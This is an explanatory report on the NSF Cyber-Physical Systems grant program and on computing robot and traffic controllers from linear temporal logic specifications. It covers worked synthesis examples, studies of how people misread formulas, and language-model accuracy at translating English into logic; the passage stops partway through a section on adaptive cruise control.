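# The NSF Cyber-Physical Systems Program and Controller Synthesis from Temporal Logic

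## The program, its awards and the other funders

A cyber-physical system (CPS), such as a robot, a car or a set of traffic lights, is a machine or network in which software senses and controls physical processes. The controller is the program that chooses the system's next action from what the system senses, and its mistakes have physical consequences. Since 2009 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, has run a grant program for such systems. Part of the money went to researchers who wanted mathematical guarantees about how controllers behave. The most prominent include Hadas Kress-Gazit (Cornell University), George Pappas (University of Pennsylvania), Calin Belta (then at Boston University), Ufuk Topcu (University of Texas at Austin) and Richard Murray (Caltech).

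Their work begins with a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) give examples of tasks for a mobile robot, such as visiting four rooms in any order, going to one room before another, staying out of a certain corridor, and heading for a particular room on seeing a particular person. They write these tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, "always" can express that the robot stays out of the corridor throughout its run, and "eventually" that it visits a room at some point.

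In correct-by-construction synthesis, an algorithm computes the controller from the specification and a model of the system, so an engineer doesn't have to write it by hand and test it until the errors stop appearing. The controller satisfies the specification whenever the model and the assumptions hold. These usually include an environment assumption about how the surroundings may behave, and the guarantee no longer applies if they behave otherwise. If the algorithm cannot guarantee the task, it produces no controller, and the user knows to look for a problem in the task description. The idea comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science that, as Boston University's *Efficient Traffic Management* explains, develops ways to prove that programs and digital circuits operate correctly.

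### How the program began

Before it had a CPS program, NSF funded work of this kind through Embedded and Hybrid Systems (EHS). That program supported research on computers inside machines and on "hybrid" systems, which combine the discrete steps of software with continuous motion. The University of Illinois' *What is Cyber-physical Computing* lists four meetings that followed: an NSF workshop in Austin in October 2006, two national meetings on networked control and high-confidence software later that autumn, and an industry round table in May 2007. In August 2007 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published a report on computing research, and NSF cited the report's recommendations when it launched the CPS program.

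The program's founding call for proposals was NSF solicitation 08-611, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, with a deadline of February 27, 2009. NSF's computing and engineering directorates issued it together and described a partly mathematical problem. Computer scientists work with discrete mathematics and engineers mostly with continuous mathematics, so the two groups designed the software and the physical machinery separately, with incompatible tools. They compensated with wide safety margins and extensive testing. Certification had come to account for more than half the total cost of a system. Without a unifying theory, NSF wrote, it was "impossible to guarantee safety and performance by design". Correct-by-construction synthesis directly addresses that problem, though NSF also asked for much else.

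The solicitation had three themes. "Foundations" covered new theories, models and algorithms for analysis and design. "Methods and Tools" covered programming languages, software tools and algorithms for formally verifying the properties of combined systems, and much of the temporal-logic work fits here. "Components, Run-time Substrates, and Systems" covered hardware, software platforms and complete engineered systems. Applicants could propose a small project (up to $200,000 a year for three years), a medium one (up to $500,000 a year for three years) or a large one (up to $1 million a year for five years).

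NSF expected to spend about $30 million on 30 to 40 awards. NSF's *CPS* (2010), a slide report on the first year, lists 642 proposals for 527 projects, which requested a total of $580 million. NSF awarded $45 million, including $15.8 million in stimulus money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act. The other $29.2 million was close to the original plan, so about a third of the first year's funding existed only because of the recession. NSF funded 58 research projects: 30 of 248 small ones, 26 of 249 medium ones and 2 of 29 large ones, or about one in nine overall. Vanderbilt University won a further award to run a "virtual organization", CPS-VO, which hosts project pages and helps researchers in the program find one another.

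### What the awards were for

CPS-VO's public records give the dates and abstracts of most of the awards, and show that some projects are much more closely related to synthesis from temporal logic than others.

Kress-Gazit entered the program in its first year, as a co-investigator on a Cornell project under Mark Campbell. According to CPS-VO's *Tightly Integrated Perception and Planning in Intelligent Robotics*, the project grew out of the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars in which small perception errors had spread into the planning software and caused near misses and minor accidents. The Cornell team attributed these problems to planners treating the probabilistic output of perception as certain. One of the project's three tasks was to give probabilistic guarantees for high-level behavior. Kress-Gazit's next CPS award, *High-Level Perception and Control for Autonomous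 Reconfigurable Modular Robots*, was for robots that break into pieces and reassemble in other shapes. It aimed to turn a user's task into provably correct control, or to explain why the robot could not do the task. The 2018 award *Syntax-Guided Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* was for software that would design the machine as well as its controller from building blocks the user chooses.

Kress-Gazit's CAREER award, one of NSF's grants for early-career faculty, is less clearly a CPS award. It funded directly relevant work on guarantees for tasks that a person specifies in temporal logic and a robot carries out in an uncertain world. But Grantome, a database of research grants, lists it under NSF's computer and network systems division and doesn't name the program that funded it. The CPS program began accepting CAREER proposals only in 2013, according to a timeline by the NSF program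 officers Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter in *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities*. Kress-Gazit's award started in 2010, so there is no good reason to credit it to CPS.

Murray's first CPS award, from 2009, was for control by many simple, slow processors in devices with very little power to spare, according to CPS-VO's *Control Design for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Slow Computing*. The papers on Murray Wiki's *Control Design for Cyberphysical Systems Using Slow Computing* concern insect-inspired flight, control with time delays and robots that learn how their own sensors work. None is about temporal logic, although his group was publishing on temporal-logic planning in 2009.

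A better match is the 2016 project described in CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems). It received a Frontier award, the program's largest class of grant, for teams from several universities. The team set out to design the controller and the human interface together for cars and drones that share control with a person, and to prove properties of the whole system, including the rules for switching between human and machine. The TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016) gives the amount as $4.6 million over five years. The money is harder to trace because a joint project like this has more than one award number. CPS-VO lists Caltech's part under 1544714, while Murray Wiki's *VeHICaL* credits papers to 1545126.

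Belta's first CPS award as lead investigator was for *Efficient Control Synthesis and Learning in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*. He and his partners proposed that robots in a team use grammatical inference, a method from linguistics for working out a language's rules from examples, to learn how their surroundings behave and revise their own specifications to suit. Each robot could then work from a local specification, and nobody would have to build one enormous model of all the robots. His later project with Murat Arcak of the University of California, Berkeley, applied formal specifications to traffic lights and highway on-ramps, with requirements such as every queue eventually emptying. Boston University's *Reducing Highway Congestion thru Software* gives the project's budget as $1 million over three years.

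Topcu's *Autonomy Protocols* combined a specification language based on LTL with models of how people operate cars and other complex machines. His CAREER award, *Provably Correct Shared Control for Human-Embedded Autonomous Systems*, funded work on what "provably correct" can mean when a person is part of the system. The CPS program probably funded the award, since CPS-VO lists it among its projects and the program was taking CAREER proposals by the time it started in 2017, but this evidence isn't conclusive.

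Meeko Oishi of the University of New Mexico led the 2019 Frontier project on human-machine autonomy, which included Topcu and moved further from temporal logic. CPS-VO's *Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS* emphasizes models of a person's mental state, and its formal assurance comes from a monitor that estimates the probability of trouble ahead. Bowling (2026), in *Autonomy for the people*, reports that the $5.5 million project has ended after producing 84 papers and 12 doctorates. At a final demonstration in summer 2025, a language model coached volunteers as they landed a simulated drone, and other software assigned rescue tasks to two drone operators based on how overloaded each seemed.

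Pappas and Kostas Daniilidis are listed as co-investigators on a medium award that Nikolai Matni led at Pennsylvania. Cameras give a robot rich data but no simple measurement, and a learned vision system may err in ways that are hard to predict. *Robust Learning for Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* proposed treating such a system as a "noisy virtual sensor" with a known range of error, so that the planning and control software could allow for the error and keep its guarantees.

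The list also includes an award that none of the five researchers led. In 2013 NSF gave $4 million over four years for work on correct-by-design control software. Jessy Grizzle of the University of Michigan led the team, which included Paulo Tabuada, Aaron Ames and Necmiye Ozay. NSF's *National Science Foundation Announces Projects to Expand the Frontiers of Cyber-Physical Systems* names cars, prostheses and manufacturing as applications. The team chose systems so fast that "a computing delay of a few milliseconds" can be catastrophic, according to CPS-VO's *Correct-by-Design Control Software Synthesis for Highly Dynamic Systems*.

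The dollar figures below are totals for whole teams and come from announcements by NSF, universities and research centers. CPS-VO's award records don't list amounts. NSF used to call the medium class "Synergy".

| Researcher | Project | Class | Award number | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kress-Gazit (Campbell led) | Tightly Integrated Perception and Planning in Intelligent Robotics | Medium | 0931686 | 2009–2013 | – |
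| Kress-Gazit | Formal Methods for Robotics and Automation | CAREER (no evidence of CPS funding) | 0953365 | 2010–2015 | – |
| Kress-Gazit | High-Level Perception and Control for Autonomous Reconfigurable Modular Robots | Synergy | 1329692 | 2013–2016 | – |
| Kress-Gazit | Syntax-Guided Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems | Small | 1837506 | 2018–2024 | – |
| Murray | Control Design for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Slow Computing | Small | 0931746 | 2009–2013 | – |
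| Murray, Seshia and others | VeHICaL | Frontier | 1544714, 1545126 | 2016–2021 | $4.6 million |
| Belta | Efficient Control Synthesis and Learning in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems | Medium | 1035588 | 2010–2015 | – |
| Belta and Arcak | Efficient Traffic Management | Synergy | 1446151 | 2015–2017 | $1 million |
| Topcu | Autonomy Protocols | Synergy | 1550212 | 2015–2018 | – |
| Topcu | Provably Correct Shared Control for Human-Embedded Autonomous Systems | CAREER (CPS funding likely) | 1652113 | 2017–2024 | – |
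| Topcu (Oishi led) | Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS | Frontier | 1836900, 1836952 | 2019–2025 | $5.5 million |
| Pappas (Matni led) | Robust Learning for Perception-Based Autonomous Systems | Medium | 2038873 | 2020–2024 | – |
| Grizzle, Tabuada and others | Correct-by-Design Control Software Synthesis for Highly Dynamic Systems | Frontier | 1239085 (UCLA's part) | Four years, announced 2013 | $4 million |

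### Did CPS money create the field?

Work on temporal-logic control in robotics began before the awards in the table. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas submitted their paper on an early and influential method for computing a robot's controller from an LTL task on November 6, 2008, and proposals to the CPS program were due the following February. The paper extended a method that the group had already published. They acknowledged two NSF grants, one from EHS (0311123) and one from Information Technology Research (0324977), and the Army Research Office.

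At Caltech, too, the early money came from outside the CPS program. The group's 2009 paper on receding-horizon planning, which breaks a large synthesis problem into a series of smaller ones, credits the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and Boeing. Its successor, *Receding Horizon Control for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2010), credits the same two funders and also thanks Kress-Gazit for discussions about synthesis. The two groups were exchanging ideas, then, though no CPS grant supported either paper. Military and industrial money continued to support the subject at Caltech. Wolff's thesis there on control from temporal logic credits an NSF graduate fellowship, a defense fellowship and Boeing.

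Other parts of NSF also paid for synthesis. Boston University's *A formal approach to the control of stochastic dynamic systems* describes a grant from a program on dynamical systems to Sean Andersson and Belta (0928776) for finding the control inputs most likely to satisfy a probabilistic specification. Kress-Gazit's group at Cornell has also had grants from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Office of Naval Research and Toyota, along with a share of a large NSF project on program synthesis that ran from 2012 to 2017.

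NSF as a whole has a better claim to having helped start the field than its CPS program does. One of the three grants behind the 2009 robot paper came from EHS, which NSF listed as a seed program for CPS in its first-year report. On that view, NSF began supporting the field through EHS and continued through CPS. But the Army, the Air Force and Boeing were also providing funding at the time, so it would be hard to argue that the early results depended on NSF alone.

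The stronger case for the CPS program is the work it funded next. In their 2009 paper, Kress-Gazit and colleagues assumed perfect sensors, a fully known workspace and a robot with very simple motion, and they left relaxing some of these assumptions to future research. Several CPS awards addressed these and other limits of the method. Campbell's project took on unreliable perception, and Matni's returned to it a decade later, when much of perception relied on machine learning. Grizzle's team worked on fast and complicated motion. Belta and Arcak moved from single robots to road networks, and Topcu and Murray brought in human operators, whom the 2009 paper did not model. Defense money might have supported some of this work. But the CPS program kept university groups on these problems for well over a decade, and its Frontier awards put control theorists and computer scientists on the same projects,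 which was much of what NSF had wanted in 2009.

### A separate program for learned systems

In 2023 NSF opened another program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A learning-enabled system has at least one part, such as vision or control, that is trained on data. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures supplemented NSF's funding. Matni and Pappas won one of the awards and have worked on closely related questions under both this program and CPS. Results credited only to the newer award are not CPS results, even if they build on the earlier project.

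### The program since 2025

Between 2009 and 2025 the CPS program made 1,424 awards worth about $856 million, according to Dubey and colleagues, or roughly $600,000 per award. In 2025 NSF stopped issuing a separate solicitation for the program. It merged CPS with Smart and Connected Communities, a program for technology that serves particular towns and groups, and folded it into solicitation 25-543, Future Computing Research, which covers the computing directorate's core programs. Gigax's *NSF Solicitation Seeks Proposals to Advance Future Cyber-Physical Systems Research* describes the merged program's two tracks, one for foundational research and one for projects that researchers develop with a defined community of users, such as emergency responders. Formal methods still have a place in the foundational track, where NSF's program officers list verification and assurance among the topics,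 including for systems that contain AI.

The money per project has changed more. The previous rules, on NSF's archived *CyberPhysical Systems (CPS)* page, let a Frontier team request up to $7 million over four or five years. The new solicitation has no size classes and caps each project at $1 million over at most four years. NSF expects a typical project to cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year and discourages anything above $300,000 in any year. Belta and Arcak's traffic project would fit just under the cap, but the three Frontier awards in the table, at $4 million to $5.5 million, would far exceed it. A large team would now have to look to another NSF program or split its work into separate proposals. Each researcher may submit only two proposals a year across all the directorate's core programs. Researchers can now apply at any time, since the new solicitation has target dates and no deadlines.

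Within months, on December 15, 2025, NSF announced a reorganization. In a letter to researchers the next month, NSF (2026) described a new structure for the computing directorate, in which six thematic sections replace the old divisions. One is named Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems. The directorate's leaders wrote that its research focus was unchanged and that researchers would find familiar programs in "their logical location". They also gave program officers more freedom to decide how many outside reviews a proposal needs before NSF funds or rejects it.

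## Computing a controller from a temporal-logic task

The 2009 paper by Kress-Gazit and colleagues illustrates synthesis with examples small enough to check by hand. Synthesis starts by representing the robot and its surroundings as propositions, statements that are either true or false at any moment. Sensor propositions describe the surroundings ("the robot sees a person"). Robot propositions describe the robot's location and actions ("the robot is in room 3", "the camera is on"). A run is an endless sequence of time steps, each with its own list of true propositions.

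### The form of a task

LTL adds four main operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⇒):

- ○p, "next": p is true at the next step.
- ◇p, "eventually": p is true now or at some later step.
- □p, "always": p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q, "until": q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that.

Formulas can also combine operators. LTL expresses a patrol with □◇p, which means that however long the robot has been running, p will happen at some later time, so p happens infinitely often.

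Kress-Gazit and colleagues write every task in the form φᵉ ⇒ φˢ, where φᵉ is the assumption about the environment and φˢ is the requirement on the robot. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so the guarantee lapses if the environment violates the assumption. Both φᵉ and φˢ have three parts: initial conditions, "always" rules about what may follow from one step to the next, and goals that must be met infinitely often. The robot's transition rules may refer to the newest sensor readings because the robot senses before it acts.

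### Synthesis as a game

The synthesis algorithm, which Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar published in 2006, treats the task as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment first sets the sensor values, within its transition rules, and the robot then chooses its next location and actions. The robot wins if it achieves each of its goals infinitely often, or if the environment fails to achieve its own. A specification is realizable if some controller wins against every permitted behavior of the environment.

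Raman, Piterman and colleagues describe the calculation in *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control*. The algorithm works backward from the states that satisfy a goal, adding every state from which the robot can be sure of reaching that set in one step, whatever the sensor readings. It repeats this until no more states qualify. With several goals, it keeps only the states from which the robot can reach each goal in turn and then start again with the first. If the final set contains every permitted starting state, the algorithm can extract a controller from the intermediate results.

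The robot can also satisfy the formula without doing its job, by making one of the specification's assumptions false. Suppose the specification assumes that a door keeps opening, but the robot can hold the door shut. If it does, the left side of the implication is false, so the formula is true whatever else the robot does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out this possibility, and the person writing the specification has to avoid it.

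Restricting the form of the task makes the calculation feasible. For general LTL, the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, growing roughly like 2^(2^k) for a formula of length k, which is about 4 billion for k = 5 and 18 quintillion for k = 6. Tasks in the restricted form belong to a class called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), for which synthesis takes O(n³) time in the number of states n. Doubling the number of states makes the calculation about eight times as long at worst.

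The number of states is still a serious limit, since each new proposition can double it. In 2009 an ordinary desktop computer took a few seconds to produce a controller with a few hundred states, and about an hour for one with 50,000. GR(1) also can't express some tasks, such as ◇□p, which says that p stays true forever after some unknown moment. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that this rarely mattered for the robot tasks they encountered.

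### The search for Nemo

In the main example, a robot moves around a workspace with 12 regions. It has to look for Nemo in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it finds him, it should stay where it is and turn on its camera. If he disappears, it should turn the camera off and go back to searching.

This takes 14 propositions: one for the sensor (s, "the robot sees Nemo"), 12 for the regions (r₁ to r₁₂) and one for the camera. The English instructions become the following specification.

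| Part | Assumption about Nemo | Requirement on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The robot does not see Nemo | It is in region 1, 2 or 3 with the camera off |
| Transition | While the robot is outside regions 1, 3, 5 and 8, s keeps its value | It stays put or moves to an adjacent region; it is in exactly one region at a time; if it sees Nemo, it stays and has the camera on; otherwise the camera is off |
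| Goal | None | For each of regions 1, 3, 5 and 8, it is infinitely often either there or looking at Nemo |

The assumption in the transition row is □((¬r₁ ∧ ¬r₃ ∧ ¬r₅ ∧ ¬r₈) ⇒ (○s ⇔ s)), where ⇔ means "has the same truth value as". The goal for region 1 is □◇(r₁ ∨ s). Without the "∨ s", a robot that found Nemo and stayed with him would fail, because it would never visit the other three regions again.

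Fourteen true-or-false propositions have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, but the rules exclude nearly all of them. The robot is in exactly one region at a time, and the camera is on exactly when Nemo is in view. The robot can see Nemo in only four regions, and it has to stay where it is while it sees him. If all 12 regions connect, that leaves 16 states, 12 without Nemo and four with him. The controller is an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for the permitted moves. It may contain several copies of the same state, because the robot also has to keep track of which region to search next.

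The automaton only determines which region to enter, so each move also needs a low-level controller that can steer the robot there from any point in its current region. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used an existing method that steers the robot down the slope of a function that decreases toward the exit. To find this function, the method maps the region onto a disk, solves a standard equation there and maps the solution back. In their sample run, the robot starts in region 3 and finds Nemo in region 5, where it stops and turns on the camera. When he disappears, it resumes the search.

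If the robot suddenly sees Nemo in region 9, the automaton has no transition to follow, because the assumptions rule this out. The program will most likely halt. The same can happen if someone picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere. The guarantee covers neither case, so the robot can stop without violating it.

Even when the assumptions hold, the paper's guarantee depends on perfect sensors, a fully known map, and a finite model of motion that includes only moves the robot can physically make. In a later review, *Synthesis for Robots*, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) say that a correct controller doesn't mean the robot will never fail. Success in the real world depends on how well the model fits.

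### Catching a contradictory rule

The 2009 paper's second example is harder. A robot in a workspace with 35 regions has to herd dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points. It attracts dogs with a bone, cats with a trail of yarn and mice with a flute. Ten further rules restrict what it may do, and the first version of rule 9 contained a mistake. These were the three rules involved:

- Rule 1: never herd a dog and a cat at the same time.
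- Rule 6: on sensing a dog, start herding it, unless already herding a cat.
- Rule 9, first version: on sensing a cat, start herding it, unless already herding a mouse.

Each rule is sensible on its own, but the rules conflict if a dog and a cat appear together while the robot is herding nothing. Rule 6 then requires the bone, rule 9 requires the yarn, and rule 1 forbids using both. The algorithm therefore found no winning strategy and produced no controller. Synthesis succeeded after the team added an exception to rule 9 for when the robot also senses a dog. Ordinary testing could easily have missed this mistake because it matters only when two animals appear at once.

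Synthesis detects rules that conflict or that the robot can't carry out, but not consistent, achievable rules that differ from what the user meant.

### Splitting a long task into short ones

The number of states grows especially fast when the surroundings can vary in many ways. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2009) considers a car on a two-lane road with obstacles that it discovers as it drives. On a road of length L, the car itself has 242 × L possible states, and each of the 2L stretches of lane can be blocked or clear, so the controller could need up to 242 × L × 2^(2L) states. That is about 46,000 for a road of length 3 and more than 10²¹ for a road of length 30.

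The solution uses receding-horizon planning, a control-engineering method in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. An obstacle 20 units away rarely affects what the car should do now. The solution divides the states into groups ordered by their distance from the goal. For each group, it synthesizes a small controller that obeys all the safety rules and eventually brings the car to a group closer to the goal. The car then switches to that group's controller.

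The danger is that one controller could finish in a position from which the next can't succeed. To prevent this, the method uses an invariant, a condition Φ that holds at the start and that every small controller must preserve. In the driving example, part of Φ concerns a car whose only available moves are into the right lane. The right lane must not be blocked both at the car's current position and at the next one. The guarantee for the whole journey holds under the following conditions:

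- The groups cover all the states.
- Every permitted starting state satisfies Φ.
- From every group, some controller can reach a closer group while keeping to the safety rules and to Φ, whatever the environment does within its assumptions.

Since there are finitely many groups and each controller brings the car closer, it must eventually arrive.

With a horizon of two units, synthesis took 1,230 seconds and produced an automaton with 2,845 states. The method let a simulated car drive a road of length 30, although the team's computer could not otherwise have handled one longer than 3. The guarantee depended on assumptions, including that obstacles never block both lanes at the same point.

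*TuLiP* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and colleagues, 2011) describes the group's software for the method. The toolbox builds a finite model of a system with linear dynamics, then synthesizes a controller or, if the task is unrealizable, lists starting states from which the environment can defeat any controller. For receding-horizon planning, it writes the short specifications and checks the conditions above. It can also search for Φ by starting with no restriction and ruling out losing states until every short task is realizable. This search failed on the driving problem because there were too many states, so a person had to write Φ using the software's hints. TuLiP then confirmed that this Φ worked.

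*Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2010), a longer version of the research, added a way to respond when the real system departs from the model. In its example, a self-driving car in a city copes with some violations of its assumption about the environment, where the Nemo robot would probably have halted.

### Whether people understand the formulas

In the 2009 simulation, the car drove close to the line between the lanes even on a clear road. It could still swerve from there if an obstacle appeared, and the specification didn't require it to keep to the middle of its lane. This was harmless, but it shows that a controller can satisfy a specification without behaving as people expect. People have to notice such mismatches, which is hard if they misread the formulas.

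In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people read specifications. The title stands for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic", a play on signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities and time limits. The researchers recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, in a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case showed the players' positions and a specification for the blue team, written as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, no plan could satisfy it, or blue could satisfy it and still lose.

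On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Accepting a faulty specification is the more dangerous mistake when checking a robot. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Surprisingly, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three formats, although participants preferred the English text.

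The study is limited because its participants were new to the game and because checking every possible plan is harder than checking a single run. But practice with logic doesn't remove the problem. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students and researchers who already knew LTL and found that turning English into formulas was "fraught with errors". Siu and colleagues note that people in that study did better at turning formulas into English.

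One option is to let people write specifications in restricted English. LTLMoP, a toolkit from Kress-Gazit's group, translates sentences that follow a fixed grammar into LTL. This helps with writing specifications, where *Little Tricky Logic* found most of the errors. It probably helps less with checking them, since the English format helped little in Siu's study.

Another approach is to explain why a task is impossible. LTLMoP reports a cause when synthesis fails, and the 2018 review describes methods that suggest the smallest change that would make the task achievable. Other methods propose extra assumptions about the environment, though each one narrows the guarantee. Some tools also warn about specifications that a robot could satisfy by doing nothing. None of these methods helps when a specification is achievable but wrong, like those that allowed blue to lose.

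### Translating from ordinary language

Language models can now translate unrestricted English into LTL, but their accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system was perfect or nearly so when placeholders had already replaced the concrete details, as in "prop1 until prop2". Its accuracy fell to between 46% and 60% when it also had to connect the words to a particular world, for instance by recognizing that "long chair" meant the object labeled "bench".

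Newer models also make errors when translating English into temporal logic. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), Bayat, Ozay (also a developer of TuLiP) and colleagues tested five models on 5,900 English sentences paired with formulas. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69% correctly when the prompt included examples, and GPT-5.5 translated 67% correctly. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. On instructions for a robot moving between colored regions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 48% right. The synthesis step was far more reliable. Of the correct translations that the software could handle, 97% led to a controller, and every controller satisfied its formula.

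These scores may understate how well the models can serve a real user. A random generator produced the formulas, and some were probably more convoluted than anything a person would ask of a robot. Some of the English was also faulty. The team rewrote 29% of the paraphrased sentences after checking them, and average scores rose by about 10 percentage points. Stronger models have also come out since.

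The mistakes can be hard to see. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents. On the first try, the models got between 63% and 83% right. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. A typical incorrect translation was "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which sounds right but doesn't forbid override when one of the conditions holds.

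Checking a language model's output and asking the user questions can both improve accuracy. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic checks, which raised the share of correct formulas for one of them, Mistral-7B, from 7% to 40%. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which accuracy was 86% when the system could clear up ambiguities with the user and 44% when it could not.

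Bayat's team also keeps a person involved. Their software translates each formula back into English by fixed rules, and the user must approve the translation before synthesis begins. This may catch many errors, but people did badly at a very similar task in Siu's study, where they tended to approve faulty specifications. Bayat and colleagues have left it to future work to study how this approval step affects the final controllers.

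Siu and colleagues suggested showing people example runs alongside the specification. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user never has to read a formula. The software shows the user possible runs of the robot, and the user labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so the software can search through millions. Judging one run at a time is much easier than imagining every run that a formula allows. However, the demonstration with a delivery robot used a simulated user who always knew the right answer.

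## Carrying the guarantee over to physical systems

Even when a specification expresses exactly what the user meant, synthesis only guarantees that a finite model will satisfy it. Speeds, distances and queues vary continuously, so a real car or road network has infinitely many possible states. Engineers build an abstraction, a finite model of the continuous system, and then have to prove that a controller working on the abstraction also works on the system.

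### From continuous motion to a finite model

The usual method has four steps:

1. Divide the state space, which contains every possible combination of speeds, positions and so on, into cells. The cell boundaries should line up with the specification. If it mentions a queue of 30 vehicles, no cell should contain queues both above and below 30.
2. For each cell and each available action, compute every cell the system could be in one time step later.
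3. Synthesize a controller on the resulting diagram of cells and arrows. If an action could lead to several cells, the algorithm treats the choice among them as the environment's move.
4. Refine the controller's choices into control signals. While the system is running, software measures its state, looks up the cell and applies the signal that the controller assigns to it.

The guarantee carries over if the abstraction "simulates" the real system. This means that whenever an action can take the real system from a state in cell A to a state in cell B, the abstraction has an arrow for that action from A to B. Every real run then has a matching path through the abstraction, and the controller satisfies the specification on all such paths.

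The abstraction may also have transitions that match no real motion. These don't make the controller unsafe, but they make the environment look more powerful than it is, so synthesis can fail even when a suitable controller exists. Smaller cells reduce this problem but make the model larger. With 10 divisions per dimension, a three-dimensional system has 1,000 cells and a six-dimensional one has a million. Halving the cell width in six dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 64.

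### Traffic lights

Belta and Arcak's traffic project needed one dimension for the queue on each road. *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues, 2014) studied a network with ten stretches of road, or links, and four sets of traffic lights. A grid with 10 divisions per link would have 10 billion cells. The paper acknowledges the project's CPS award, but it first appeared in 2014 and the award is listed as starting in 2015, so the award probably helped to finish the work rather than start it.

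Each time step in the model lasts 15 seconds. When a link has a green light, the number of vehicles that leave it depends on the queue length, the maximum number that can get through in one step, and the space on the roads ahead. A fixed fraction of the vehicles turns onto each road, and the number of new vehicles arriving varies within known limits.

The abstraction takes little computation because queues affect one another in predictable directions. Whatever the lights are doing, a longer queue on a link, or on one directly upstream or downstream, never shortens that link's queue at the next time step. A longer queue on an adjacent link, meaning one that leaves from the same upstream intersection, never lengthens that queue, because vehicles waiting to enter a full road hold up the ones behind them. Coogan and colleagues call this pattern of effects componentwise monotonicity.

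As a result, the longest possible next queue on a link always comes from one known corner of the starting box, and the shortest comes from the opposite corner. The software therefore needs only two calculations per link for each range of arrivals, or 20 for the whole network, even though a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners. Suppose a link at a red light holds 10 to 20 vehicles. The link feeding it has a green light and holds 0 to 10 vehicles, half of which will turn onto the first link, and up to 5 more may arrive from outside. If nothing blocks the way, the next queue is at least 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 and at most 20 + 5 + 5 = 30. The software then adds an arrow in the abstraction from the starting box to every box that overlaps the calculated ranges.

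The test network had a main road of four links crossed by smaller streets. The specification combined these requirements:

- The cross streets at every intersection get a green light infinitely often.
- Eventually, each link of the main road holds at most 30 vehicles, and this stays true forever: ◇□(x₁ ≤ 30 ∧ x₂ ≤ 30 ∧ x₃ ≤ 30 ∧ x₄ ≤ 30).
- At the fourth intersection, each green phase lasts at least two steps, for example to let pedestrians cross.

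The requirement for the main road has the form ◇□p, which GR(1) cannot express. The team instead used a more general method based on a Rabin automaton, a finite machine that tracks a run's progress toward satisfying the formula.

Coogan and colleagues divided the state space into only 408 boxes by using larger ones where there was little traffic. Even a regular grid with two divisions per link would have had 1,024. The model also recorded which of 16 light settings was in use, which brought it to 6,528 states, and the Rabin automaton had 62. On a laptop, computing the abstraction, which is often the bottleneck, took 22.4 seconds, while combining it with the automaton took 30.9 minutes and finding the strategy took 15.5 minutes.

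In a simulation with random arrivals, a fixed schedule repeatedly let three of the main road's four links fill completely. The synthesized controller prevented this by responding to the queues, and gave the cross streets a green light when doing so would not cause congestion on the main road. The proof covers every starting state and every permitted pattern of arrivals if the model's turning fractions and flow rates are right. The team did not test the controller on real roads, and the specification sets no limit on how long a driver on a cross street might wait.

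### Cruise control without a grid

The 2013 Frontier team found that a grid could be too slow even in three dimensions. In *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016) designed a controller that holds a chosen speed but slows down behind another car. Their LTL specification, based on an international standard, requires that braking and acceleration always stay within comfortable limits and that the car always be at least one second behind the car in front. If it remains behind a slower car, it must eventually settle at a gap of at least 1.4 seconds.

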